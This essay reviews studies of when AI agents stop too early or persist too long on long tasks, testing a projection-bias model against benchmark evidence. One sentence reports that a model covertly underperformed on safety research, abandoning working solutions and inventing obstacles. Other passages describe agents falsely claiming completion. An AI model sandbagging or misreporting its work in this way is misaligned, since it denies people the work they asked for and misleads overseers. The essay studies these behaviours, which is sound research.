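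Submissions made just before a stop were less likely to set a new best score than other submissions in the same runs. On AutoLab, 26% of them did, compared with 47% of the others. On FrontierSWE, the figures were 30% and 44%.

An agent that has already decided to stop will naturally save its work first, and on AutoLab recent improvement is linked to stopping only in the last few minutes of a run, so we can't conclude that submitting work makes an agent stop. Zheng and colleagues used keywords to identify submissions in which the agent was wrapping up. Agents stopped soon after 31.2% of these, but after only 4.6% of the others. In many runs, then, the last submission may be part of stopping and offer little evidence of why the agent decided to stop.

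Disappointing results may still have some effect. On FrontierSWE, a submission that repeated the previous score made an immediate stop 6.7 percentage points more likely than one that changed the score without setting a new best. On AutoLab, repeating the score made no detectable difference, but setting a new best made an immediate stop 4.4 percentage points less likely.

Because the comparison holds elapsed time fixed, it can't show whether agents become more inclined to stop as a run goes on, as they would with something like fatigue. The link between recent improvement and stopping remained after controlling for context length, which varies between runs at the same elapsed time. Context length therefore doesn't explain the link, though it could still affect stopping separately.

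### What agents say when they stop

On AutoLab, 86.7% of the agents' last messages claimed completion, and only 3.4% mentioned the time. Agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of all runs, so most of them can't have been responding to an accurate reading of how much time was left.

In about 11% of the stops, the agent had not decided to stop. In 5.0%, it announced its next step and ended its turn without taking it. In another 4.3%, it wrote a tool call as ordinary text, so the harness had nothing to run. In 1.6%, it waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Someone who saw only the unused budget might mistake these for abandoned work.

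Claims of completion may not show why an agent stopped, because it might write them out of habit. They are still somewhat informative. In 26.4% of stops, the agent claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or the point of diminishing returns. Another run of the same model later overtook 24% of these runs, compared with 46% of the runs that made other claims of completion.

Even an agent that sincerely reports diminishing returns stops for a different reason than Alice, the student who abandons her college application in Kaufmann's model. Alice knows exactly what the application is worth but changes her mind about how unpleasant it will be to finish. The agent believes there is little left to gain. If it is wrong, it has misjudged the benefit of further work, which the worker in Kaufmann's model never does.

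### What happens as tasks get larger

AutoLab's tasks have no clear end point, since a program can usually be made a little faster. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with a fixed list of goals, so the researchers could count how much work an agent left undone. They gave 1,050 tasks to agents running on five models, in seven simulated business settings such as logistics, finance and document review. They measured each task's size by having a rule-based program complete it and counting the tokens in the program's tool calls and their results. The agent could make as many tool calls as the program had needed, plus an allowance for mistakes.

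The table covers runs in which the agent submitted a final answer that failed. It shows how often the agent had met less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of its tool calls left.

| Task size (up to) | Failed final answers | Share with little done and much allowance left | Same cases as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K tokens | 206 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128K | 406 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
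| 256K | 518 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512K | 609 | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1M | 706 | 54.0% | 36.3% |

These stops are less likely than AutoLab's to be accidents. The instructions stated that a final answer was not a progress update and would end the whole task. When an agent submitted one, the harness required it to confirm by submitting again.

In one of the largest document-review tasks, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 pages, submitted a final answer, and confirmed it when asked. It had used 172 of its 1,715 tool calls. The harness had not yet summarised the agent's context, so the agent could still see all its earlier work.

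The instructions also told agents that stopped with work unfinished to explain why. These explanations could help show whether an agent believed it had finished or knew it hadn't, but Liu and colleagues do not tabulate them.

Gemini 3.8 Flash shows the pattern most strongly. When it gave a failed final answer on the largest tasks, it had met a median of 1.2% of the goals and left 96.1% of its allowance unused. In the logistics setting, it also did less total work as the tasks grew. Its completion rates imply that it arranged roughly 37 bookings when the task called for 60 to 70, about 3 when it called for 120 to 144, and about 1 when it called for 224 to 320.

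The harness also affects the failure rate. Liu and colleagues reran 50 of the finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, with the same allowances. The success rate rose from 18% to 84%, and failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. Codex differed in its tools, its handling of context and its connection to the model, so it is unclear which change helped. But the model could do most of this work, so task size alone does not fully explain its failures.

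Agents rarely gave up on a goal after failing at it. On the largest tasks, they made no further attempt at about 10% of the goals that had failed a check, compared with about 5% on the smallest. Much of the unfinished work in these runs was therefore work that agents had not reached, rather than tried and dropped.

### Research projects that become less ambitious

An agent can also abandon the hard part of a project but keep working. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two six-day research projects, and this happened in both.

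In one project on how language models' personas are structured and how to control them, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. After five hours and some encouraging results from the first, it stopped exploring without seriously testing the other two. The agent had also hoped to show that traits trained into a model carry over to behaviours outside the training, but it dropped this claim after one early test found no effect.

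In the other project, the agent had to design a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the researchers who had posed the question called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Both agents could check their remaining time and money at any point, and they did so often. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents underestimate how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work more slowly. If so, these agents overestimated how long further work would take. That would be a forecasting error, but not necessarily projection bias, since an agent could make the same error at the start of a run as at the end.

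Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that sent the agent back to work, with a fresh review of its paper, whenever it stopped with budget remaining. The agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, but most of its experiments were again too small to support its conclusions. Because the model changed along with the harness, this run can't isolate the harness's effect. It suggests, though, that making an agent spend its budget is not enough to make it pursue an ambitious idea properly.

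*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers many more research projects, with 800 runs on 100 tasks based on published science. One of its 45 types of failure is premature termination, in which an agent gives up at the first sign of trouble with its plan. Together with two other types, over-tweaking minor settings and persisting with a dead end, it accounts for roughly 390 of the 12,712 failures counted. Each type is counted at most once per run, so premature termination occurred in at most about half of the runs, and probably far fewer. The paper acknowledges that it did not compare these failures with the remaining budget, so some of the agents may have stopped because they were running low on budget.

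One of its cases comes close to projection bias. An agent had to estimate hidden quantities in six physical systems, and its score was the average of the six results. Its result for fluid flow through porous material was −12.1, while the other five were between −2.4 and +0.9. The agent correctly identified the porous-material system as the one to work on, made one more attempt at it and failed. It then spent the rest of its budget improving a result that was already good, from 0.38 to 0.79. This raised its average by about 0.07, whereas halving the shortfall on the porous-material system would have raised it by about 1.

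The agent started the hardest part of the job, found it difficult and switched to something easier while budget remained. It logged that it stopped because it had come to think the data would not allow a better result. There is no sign that it had also changed its estimate of the effort required.

### What projection bias would require

Projection bias can explain a stop only if the agent takes on an ambitious task, later raises its estimate of the effort needed to finish it, and drops it for that reason. The higher estimate must also come from the agent's present state, not from something it has learned about the task.

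Agents in the studies took up many ambitious tasks and then dropped them. None of the studies recorded how much effort an agent thought finishing would take as it got closer to giving up. In the research projects, where the agents' reasons are clearest, failed tests lowered the agents' estimates of the chance of success.

An agent may also leave work unfinished and budget unused for other reasons, even if it correctly forecasts how much budget the task will need. It may wrongly believe that it has finished, as most of the AutoLab messages suggest. It may treat the end of one stage as the end of the job, as when it announces the next step and ends its turn. It may stop because it thinks its context is nearly full. It may also object to the work. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles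 on safety research, apparently in connection with ethical doubts.

The predictions of projection bias also depend on how a benchmark rewards work. AutoLab and FrontierSWE give credit for partial progress, so they resemble Anna's studying more than Alice's application. If agents on these benchmarks had Anna's bias, and the work became steadily more burdensome while its gains declined, they would plan too much, as she does, but would not stop too early.

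Real progress on AutoLab is less smooth than Anna's because scores rise in jumps averaging about 14 points. Reaching the next jump is a small all-or-nothing task, and an agent could abandon it partway, as Alice does. Most final submissions did not beat the run's earlier best, and some may be abandoned attempts that the agent saved before stopping. The agents' claims that they had finished make this explanation less likely for most stops, but the logs don't rule it out.

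The business tasks in *SkillHorizon* are closer to Alice's situation, because a task succeeds only if the agent meets every requirement. They also show a pattern that Kaufmann's model can reproduce. Suppose the application gets longer while Alice's reward stays at 11, α stays at 0.5, and the cost function stays the same.

| Length of application | What Alice does |
|---|---|
| 5.5 hours | Finishes |
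| 5.8 hours | Quits after 84 minutes |
| 6 hours | Quits after 51 minutes |
| 6.5 hours | Quits after 8 minutes |
| 7 hours | Never starts |

Like Gemini with its bookings, Alice does less work in total when the job is bigger. A longer application seems like more effort from the start, so it takes less tiredness to make her quit.

This is the best match between the model and agents' behaviour in these studies, but a simpler explanation fits just as well. An agent might read the list of goals, judge that it can't complete them all, do a few and submit. Its estimate of the effort required would be high throughout, whereas Alice's rises as she works. Gemini also had no stated reward to weigh against the effort. To tell the two explanations apart, Liu and colleagues would have had to ask the agent at regular intervals how much work it thought remained and whether finishing was worth it.

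Kaufmann's model also predicts that a worker whose costs rise steadily will quit in the first half of the task. AutoLab's median of 32% doesn't confirm this, because it measures the share of the budget used rather than the share of the task completed. An agent that finishes a three-hour job with a ten-hour budget has used 30% of the budget and abandoned nothing. The benchmark's designers chose the budget limits, and open-ended tasks have no halfway point to measure against.

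*SkillHorizon* measures the share of goals met, which is closer to the share of the task done. But its headline figure can't be used to test the prediction, because it counts only stops with less than a quarter of the goals met, which are all in the first half by definition. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's failed final answers, the median share of goals met was 66.7% on the smallest tasks, so most of those stops came after the halfway point. On the largest tasks, the median was 17.1%. The late stops would count against the prediction if the agent had knowingly given up, but it may have thought it was done. Goals also differ in difficulty, so the share met is only a rough measure of progress.

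### What early stops cost

Many runs that stop early could have scored higher by continuing. For each run that ended early, Zheng and colleagues looked for other runs of the same model on the same task that were still going at that moment and had a score within five points. By the deadline, these other runs had gained 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. When they matched the AutoLab runs more strictly, for instance by how recently each had improved, the gains were between 4.7 and 8.4 points.

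The runs that continued may still have differed from those that stopped in ways their scores don't show. For example, an agent with a promising idea left to try has more reason to continue. A direct test would force stopped agents to continue, but neither benchmark did this. Zheng and colleagues cite one that did, Infrathon, in which a harness prevented agents from stopping in three selected runs and their scores rose by 7–25%. Three selected runs are weak evidence of how large the gain would usually be.

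Another remedy is for the harness to start a fresh run whenever an agent quits. Zheng and colleagues calculated the effect of this from recorded runs, which include the time and score of each submission. If a run ended at 30% of the budget, they followed it with another recorded run of the same model on the same task for the remaining 70%, and kept the best score from either. This added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. GPT-5.5, which stopped earliest, gained 13.4 points on AutoLab. The gain depends on keeping the best work, because returning whatever the last run ended with would have lowered scores by 7.7 and 8.6 points compared with a single run.

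The benchmark scores leave out the cost of the agent's time, whereas Kaufmann subtracts the effort of the work from its reward. This difference could explain why these results seem to conflict with Kaufmann's, where Alice is right to quit and a commitment to finish would hurt her. Restarting used an extra 26% of a task's budget on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. If a full budget of agent time costs $100, the extra points cost about $6 each on both benchmarks, so the early stops hurt only users who value a point at more than that.

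Alice is also right to quit only because she knows the reward and still underestimates the remaining effort. An agent that stops because it wrongly believes it has finished has not weighed the reward against the remaining effort, and it may abandon work that is well worth doing. If the lost points are worth more than the effort needed to earn them, this is some evidence against projection bias as the cause, at least for runs that resemble a single session of Alice's work.

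## When do agents carry on with work they should drop?

Agents also persist too long with some tasks, such as searching a source that returns nothing useful, retrying an edit that the system has rejected, or spending half a run checking code that is already correct. In most of these cases, the agent fails to act on evidence it already has or can't tell that the work is done, and neither requires a mistake about how much effort later work will take. These cases don't rule out projection bias by themselves, because it can also make a worker persist.

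### How a worker with projection bias persists

In Kaufmann's model, some rewards lead Alice to finish a college application that isn't worth doing. An agent that finishes a worthless task could therefore also have projection bias.

An experimenter could distinguish Alice's persistence from other kinds. Her estimate of the remaining effort rises early on, so if an agent persisted and its estimate never rose, that would count against projection bias. Alice also stops whenever her estimates favor stopping, so an agent that carries on when its own estimates favor stopping is making a different mistake.

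The bias also doesn't make her check finished work for too long. Each further check of the same code is usually worth less than the one before. When benefits decline like this, a worker with projection bias stops at the right time, as Anna does.

### Noticing failure too late

In Lin and colleagues' replays of failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after the agent had used 60% of its budget. Most of the change in these ratings came in the last fifth of the run.

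Alice's error would have largely disappeared by then, since her estimate is only 12.5% too low when she is 60% of the way through the task. The comparison is loose, because the share of the budget used is not the same as the share of the task completed. Still, optimism that lasts this long looks more like overconfidence than projection bias.

Lin and colleagues also calculated that having the harness end each run at the first "impossible" verdict would save 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In the table, a false alarm is an "impossible" verdict during a run that later succeeded.

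| Model | Failed runs it would stop | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The savings were largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero in Search-R1, where runs are short. The models gave these verdicts only when asked during a replay, so the results don't show that agents had reached the same conclusion during the original run and ignored it.

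Agents sometimes carry on with failing work because they have not yet seen any sign of failure. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks by older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half were beyond recovery by about step 12, but it took until around step 16 for half to show any visible sign of failure. The researchers judged with hindsight when a run was beyond recovery, whereas an agent still working at step 14 often had no sign that it should stop.

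### Judging a source useless and searching on

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on the signs they do notice. Seven agents answered questions that required combining facts from two documents. Each agent had eight actions to search ten paragraphs and answer. In some runs, the researchers replaced every search result with a paragraph about something else. In others, the search tool recovered after one to three failures, so giving up immediately was not always right. The researchers asked the models what they thought of each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that asking would not affect the run.

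The models whose judgments were recorded rated the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 1 of 284 questions. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 of them right, even though its searches had found nothing.

Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it kept searching, which could explain part of why it continued. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering immediately, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. Alice would have stopped at all of them. These estimates are self-reports, which may not match whatever determines the agents' actions.

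Zhang and colleagues also told the agents that each search carried a penalty of 0.05, while a correct answer was worth 1. The three smallest models still waited until the deadline to answer. Projection bias can't explain this, because the penalty was constant.

The deadline strongly affected when these models answered. On questions with a failing tool, they gave 51–79% of their answers on the eighth action when the prompt stated a limit of eight. With a limit of sixteen, they typically waited until the sixteenth, which roughly doubled their searches without producing more correct answers.

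The original prompt left out both the limit and the fact that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so some of the extra searching was reasonable. Most of the tests also used small open models. Claude Sonnet 5 responded partly to the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where a rule of stopping after five useless results would have applied.

### Obstacles an agent cannot remove

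Coding agents also persist when they can't finish without outside help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took software repairs that agents could normally attempt and added faults that only someone outside the run could fix, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. They tested eight models with a limit of 80 steps. On average, the agents had seen enough after about 7.5 steps to know that they needed help, but they then made 38.9 more tool calls. In 34.0% of the runs, they reached the limit.

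Alice misjudges only the effort she needs to finish. In these repairs, no amount of effort would have worked, so an agent that kept trying had either misjudged whether success was possible or ignored the evidence. Chen and colleagues can't tell which, because they used fixed rules to decide when the evidence was sufficient and didn't ask the agents what they believed.

### Working on after the code is correct

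In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how long coding agents keep working after solving a task. They saved the agent's code changes after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. The study covers five models, two harnesses and three sets of software problems, with one run per task. The table gives medians for successful runs with the main harness.

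| Model | Problems | Steps after the first correct version | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Python | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Nine languages | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Python | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Nine languages | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Python | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Python | 6 | 36% |

Agents spent 48–63% of the extra steps running tests and other checks, and another 15–29% looking through the code. Much of this may be sensible, because the agent can't see the hidden tests. When Qwen3-Coder solved a Python problem at some point in a run, its first edit was already correct 82% of the time. But it solved fewer than half of the problems, so if it had always stopped after its first edit, it would have handed in correct code only about 36% of the time.

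In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent kept working and ended up submitting code that failed. These figures leave out the benefit of continuing when the code is still wrong, so they don't measure whether agents check too much overall.

Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2 kept working after producing a correct version, even though their context grew by 28–78% between that point and the end of the run. Cim and colleagues didn't ask how much effort the agents expected the remaining work to take, so we don't know whether the agents' estimates rose.

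### Do agents persist because of sunk costs?

People sometimes continue a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. Alice's bias is different, since she considers only the effort still ahead of her. If agents commit the sunk-cost fallacy, it could explain why they persist even when their forecasts are correct.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a business decision from a classic experiment. The model invested $10 million in one of two company divisions and later divided another $20 million between them. When the division it had chosen did badly, the model gave it $4.65 million on average, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had chosen the division. People in the original experiment, by contrast, invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

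The model behaved differently under social pressure. When two copies of the model decided as equals, they kept favouring the failing division in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one copy advised the other. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave the division an average of 69% of the new money. But the executive's stock options were also tied to the division, so self-interest could explain the choice.

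In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found no sunk-cost effect when gpt-oss-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, responded to short business scenarios. The human studies used for comparison found an effect of about 35 percentage points. The scenarios test isolated decisions, so the results may reveal little about an agent deep into its own work.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used a setup closer to a real run. They invented small worlds in which one chain of documents led to the answer and another led to a dead end. Before an agent began, they gave it a history of either ten searches along the dead-end chain or ten irrelevant searches of about the same length. They recorded whether the agent ever reached the productive chain.

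Eight of nine models switched less often after the dead-end history, seven of them by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points and Qwen3-Next by 63.5. Describing the earlier searches as the agent's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference, which counts against a sunk-cost explanation based on the agent's own investment. Having a record of a failed approach seems to make the agent more likely to continue with it, regardless of who produced the record.

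The irrelevant history also tests for something like fatigue. Compared with no history, it reduced switching only for Qwen3-Next, by 13 points. In the other models, ten earlier steps had no effect on switching unless they followed the dead end. But the documents were very short, so this doesn't rule out an effect in much longer runs.

### What separates early stops from late ones

The best evidence concerns instructions and the harness, because researchers have changed these while keeping the model and task the same. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for requesting human help, along with instructions on when to use it, the share of blocked runs that reached the step limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Even without the tool, agents could end a run and report their work as unverified. Because the tool and instructions were added together, their effects can't be separated. The change also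 made agents stop too early in ten runs with temporary faults, where they asked for help and handed in nothing although retrying would have worked.

Prompt wording alone can also prolong a run. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) found in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* that asking agents to be especially certain added a median of 1.75 tool calls after they had already succeeded, without improving success. But when the task was ambiguous and the prompt encouraged agents to stop early, three of five runs failed because the agent hadn't read a file containing the requirements. All five runs with the ordinary prompt succeeded.

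Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents to answer after five useless results only partly worked on two of the four open models and didn't make the other two follow the evidence. When the harness enforced the rule by making an answer the only available action, every model succeeded more often with a failing search tool.

Models also differ under the same conditions. Without the help tool, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never reached the step limit on blocked repairs, while Kimi K2.5 did so in at least 73% of runs. A model that stops early on one kind of task may still persist on another. On AutoLab, Gemini 3.1 Pro used a median of 21% of its time budget, but it reached the step limit in at least 40% of the blocked repairs. The two benchmarks differ in their harnesses, budgets and tasks, so this comparison is only correlational.

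The effect of the task is clearer within Chen and colleagues' study. Agents finished within the limit in 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one, so the lasting faults caused most of the long runs. Whether agents notice a problem may also matter. *AgentAbstain* (2026) paired tasks that an agent should carry out with similar ones that it should decline. None of the 17 models got both right in more than 60% of pairs, and agents did better when they lacked a necessary tool than when they lacked information. This difference is also a correlation, because the tasks may differ in other ways.

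Having work to submit seems to make agents more willing to stop. On AutoLab, they usually stopped just after submitting work, whereas an agent that can't edit the code has no repair to submit. Zhang and colleagues' open models were 2 to 11 percentage points more likely to answer at a given step if an earlier search had found something useful than if every search had failed. This is a correlation, and the behaviour may be sensible, since an agent with some evidence can give a better answer.

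Their experiment that let agents answer from memory gives more direct evidence, because agents could submit an answer without finding anything. With this permission, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the search tool would have recovered after three failures. The permission made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B.

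## Does an agent's present state distort its forecast of later work?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The closest observed behaviour is context anxiety, in which a model hurries to finish as its context fills up. Like projection bias, it depends on the agent's state and goes away after a fresh start. But a wrong belief about how much room is left fits the evidence better than a distorted forecast of later work.

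### Wrapping up near a supposed limit

When Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that the model tracked its own context window (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). When the model estimated that it was near the limit, it summarised its work and made quicker decisions, and it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room left. Its figures for the number of tokens remaining were very precise but consistently too low.

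Anthropic saw the same behaviour in long coding runs. Compaction was not enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 working, so the developers used context resets instead. When they later ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the behaviour was gone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

This resembles Beth, who gives up on her exam every evening and starts studying again every morning. The model's willingness to work falls as a session goes on and returns in a fresh one, as Beth's does after a night's sleep. But Beth overestimates how unpleasant tomorrow's studying will be, whereas Sonnet 4.5 misjudged how many tokens it had left at that moment. A model that makes this error about its present state may stop too early even if it knows exactly how many tokens the remaining work will take.

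Cognition's remedy helps distinguish the two mistakes. Cognition switched to a version of the model with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000, and the model went back to working normally. Suppose the context has reached 180,000 tokens. The ordinary version has 20,000 left and may underestimate that number, while the larger version appears to have 820,000 left. Both versions reread the same 180,000 tokens on every turn, so if the model were projecting the burden of its current turn onto later ones, it should be equally likely to abandon its plan in both. This counts against projection bias, though Nolan's article gives no figures for how much the behaviour changed.

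The failure of compaction supports the same conclusion. A shorter history reduces the processing each turn needs, so compaction should help an agent that expects later turns to need as much processing as the current one. It may have helped Sonnet 4.5 a little, since Anthropic reports only that it wasn't sufficient. Opus 4.5 also rereads a growing context, so increased processing alone can't produce the behaviour.

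### Calling a task too long from the start

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied context anxiety more systematically. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and twelve take 4,095. The models had to write out every move, and other models then checked their reasoning for complaints that the answer would be too long to write.

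Such complaints accompanied 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's. Context anxiety became well known because of Sonnet 4.5, so the puzzle may measure something different from what Cognition saw.

The study's main result concerns estimates of finished work, so it isn't evidence of a distorted forecast. The models estimated the length of their solutions in tokens after finishing, with the solution in front of them. They guessed about 24% too high in runs with a complaint and 19% too low in runs without one. Each puzzle also began in a new conversation, with no long history built up, so any pessimism at the start must have come from the size of the puzzle. Projection bias predicts the opposite error, optimism, in an agent that has barely begun, because its first steps take little effort.

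Some of the complaints may have been justified. The paper puts a move at about 25 tokens for Claude models, which makes a twelve-disc solution about 102,000 tokens long, and these models could write at most 64,000. (The paper also credits Sonnet 4.5 with solving 2% of the twelve-disc puzzles, so the figure of 25 may be too high.)

Igbinedion and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on successful reasoning that contained no complaints, using puzzles with even numbers of discs, and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers. On five-disc puzzles, the rate of complaints fell from 0.28 to 0.12, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, or two more puzzles out of thirty. When they trained the same model on all successful reasoning, with or without complaints, accuracy fell to 47%. Writing out a solution took the same amount of work throughout, so the complaints seem to be partly learned from examples.

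### Newer models

Context anxiety is weaker in 2026 models but hasn't disappeared. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to hand over its work or trims what it is doing. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or tell the model that it has ample context left. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic suggested telling the model that its context will be compacted and that it need not stop early. These remedies change the model's estimate of its limit but not the effort that later work requires.

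Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "caution that builds up" among the differences between Claude Fable 5.2 and earlier models, and "early stopping in long agent prompts" among those for Claude Haiku 5.5. Both suggest that current models' behaviour still changes over a long session, but neither is evidence about how agents forecast their later work.

Long sessions don't always make an agent give up. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, recalls telling Fable 5 to keep working until he woke up and finding that it had made real progress for eight hours. Earlier models had stayed on task for an hour at most. The account is a customer story on the website of Anthropic, which sells the model, and the agent's persistence may reflect Alberti's instruction to keep working.

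### Copying a bias from people

An agent might also become more pessimistic about later work because tired people do in its training text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, adopt human biases that they read about.

The bias was loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The models accepted or rejected bets on a coin toss, such as winning $6 on tails and losing $5 on heads. The researchers used the answers to calculate how much weight each model gave losses relative to gains, with 1 meaning equal weight.

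| What the model read first | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people (1.96) | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting almost none (1.07) | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Without any abstract, GPT-4o's weight was 1.09. The paper behind the first abstract treats loss aversion as an error, but GPT-4o copied it anyway.

The prompt told the models to answer using only the abstract, so part of this effect may come from following that instruction. In another experiment without the instruction, the models read about an invented study in which people either avoided these bets or welcomed them. Qwen's weight was 1.74 after the first version and about 0.94 after the second, while GPT-4o's was about 1.26 and 1.07. The results were almost the same whether the invented study had 43 participants or 10,583.

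These models copied a bias from their prompt, and they might not pick one up from training data in the same way. If they did, the result could still be projection bias, because the formula describes only how a forecast depends on the present state, not where that dependence comes from. An agent whose forecasts rise with its actual token use has the bias even if it learned the pattern from novels. But if its forecasts rise only because the prompt mentions a long day's work, it is imitating a tired person rather than responding to its own token use.

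### How steady are models' answers about the future?

A change in an agent's forecast means little if the forecast also changes with the layout of the question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports such layout effects in choices between money sooner and money later.

The researchers measured impatience with a discount rate k. In the usual formula, a delay of D days divides the value of a reward by 1 + kD. People's rate was about 0.013, which makes $100 due in 100 days worth about $43 today. The language models' rates were three to eight times lower, and at a rate of 0.004 the same $100 is worth about $71. With step-by-step reasoning, a model with 4 billion parameters became less patient and one with 8 billion became more patient.

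The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet, the model still picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, chose sensibly 95–100% of the time, so this problem may matter less for the models that run most agents.

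The low discount rates suggest that present bias is less likely to explain why agents stop early than why people do. This evidence is weak, because hypothetical choices about money may not predict how an agent treats its own work.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would ask a model to forecast, from two different states, how burdensome the same later work will be. Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no such experiment. *Probe* (2023) is about learning how strongly projection bias affects individual human users. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) comes closer, because it asks models to rate how they will feel if they win or lose a sum of money, on a scale from −50 to 50. To detect projection bias, an experimenter would have to ask a model that question about the same future occasion twice, once when the model is in a good state and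 once when it is in a bad one.

Lin and colleagues asked agents for forecasts at every turn of a replayed run, but the amount of work left shrank with each turn. A change in the forecast could therefore reflect either the agent's state or the decrease in remaining work.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal that borrows its logic from the human experiments on hunger and tiredness.

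The experimenter chooses a later task, such as adding a search box to a small web application, and has agents complete it many times in fresh sessions. Suppose an average step processes 10,000 tokens. The experimenter then asks agents in the middle of other work to forecast how many tokens an average step would process if the same task were done in a fresh session. One group has a nearly empty context when it answers, and the other has a nearly full one, with each step now processing 110,000 tokens. Each agent answers in a separate copy of its conversation so that the question doesn't affect its work.

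The later session has to be fresh because further steps in a session with a full context really do take more compute. With a fresh session, the correct answer is 10,000 for both groups.

Suppose the agents with a full context answer 30,000. Then

30,000 = (1 − α) × 10,000 + α × 110,000

α = (30,000 − 10,000) / (110,000 − 10,000) = 0.2

This calculation counts the whole error as projection. If the agents with an empty context answered 14,000, something other than projection would have made their answer 4,000 too high. Subtracting their answer from 30,000 leaves 16,000, which lowers the estimate of α to 0.16.

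The experimenter should also ask both groups about a step late in a long session, where the true figure is 110,000. With α = 0.2 and no other errors, the forecasts would be as follows.

| | Step in a fresh session | Step late in a long session |
|---|---|---|
| Context nearly empty now | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Context nearly full now | 30,000 | 110,000 |

The 90,000 figure matters most for explaining ambitious plans because it corresponds to Anna's mistake in the morning, and the 30,000 figure corresponds to Beth's pessimism in the evening. An agent that simply underestimates, as Bai and colleagues' agents did before starting work, would give low figures in all four cells.

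### Ruling out other causes

Agents with a full context have usually done more work than agents with an empty one, and may have learned more from it. To equalize their experience, every agent should do the same two jobs, one long and one short, with a reset and a handoff note in between. Half do the long job last and finish with a full context, while the others do the short job last. Kaufmann's plan for an experiment on people, entered in the AEA RCT Registry in 2019, varies the order of light and heavy sessions for the same reason.

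The match isn't perfect, because a full context contains details of the long job that a handoff note leaves out. Another group should do the short job last and then receive irrelevant text until its context is equally long. If the irrelevant text raises forecasts as much as the long job does, the increase is due to context length.

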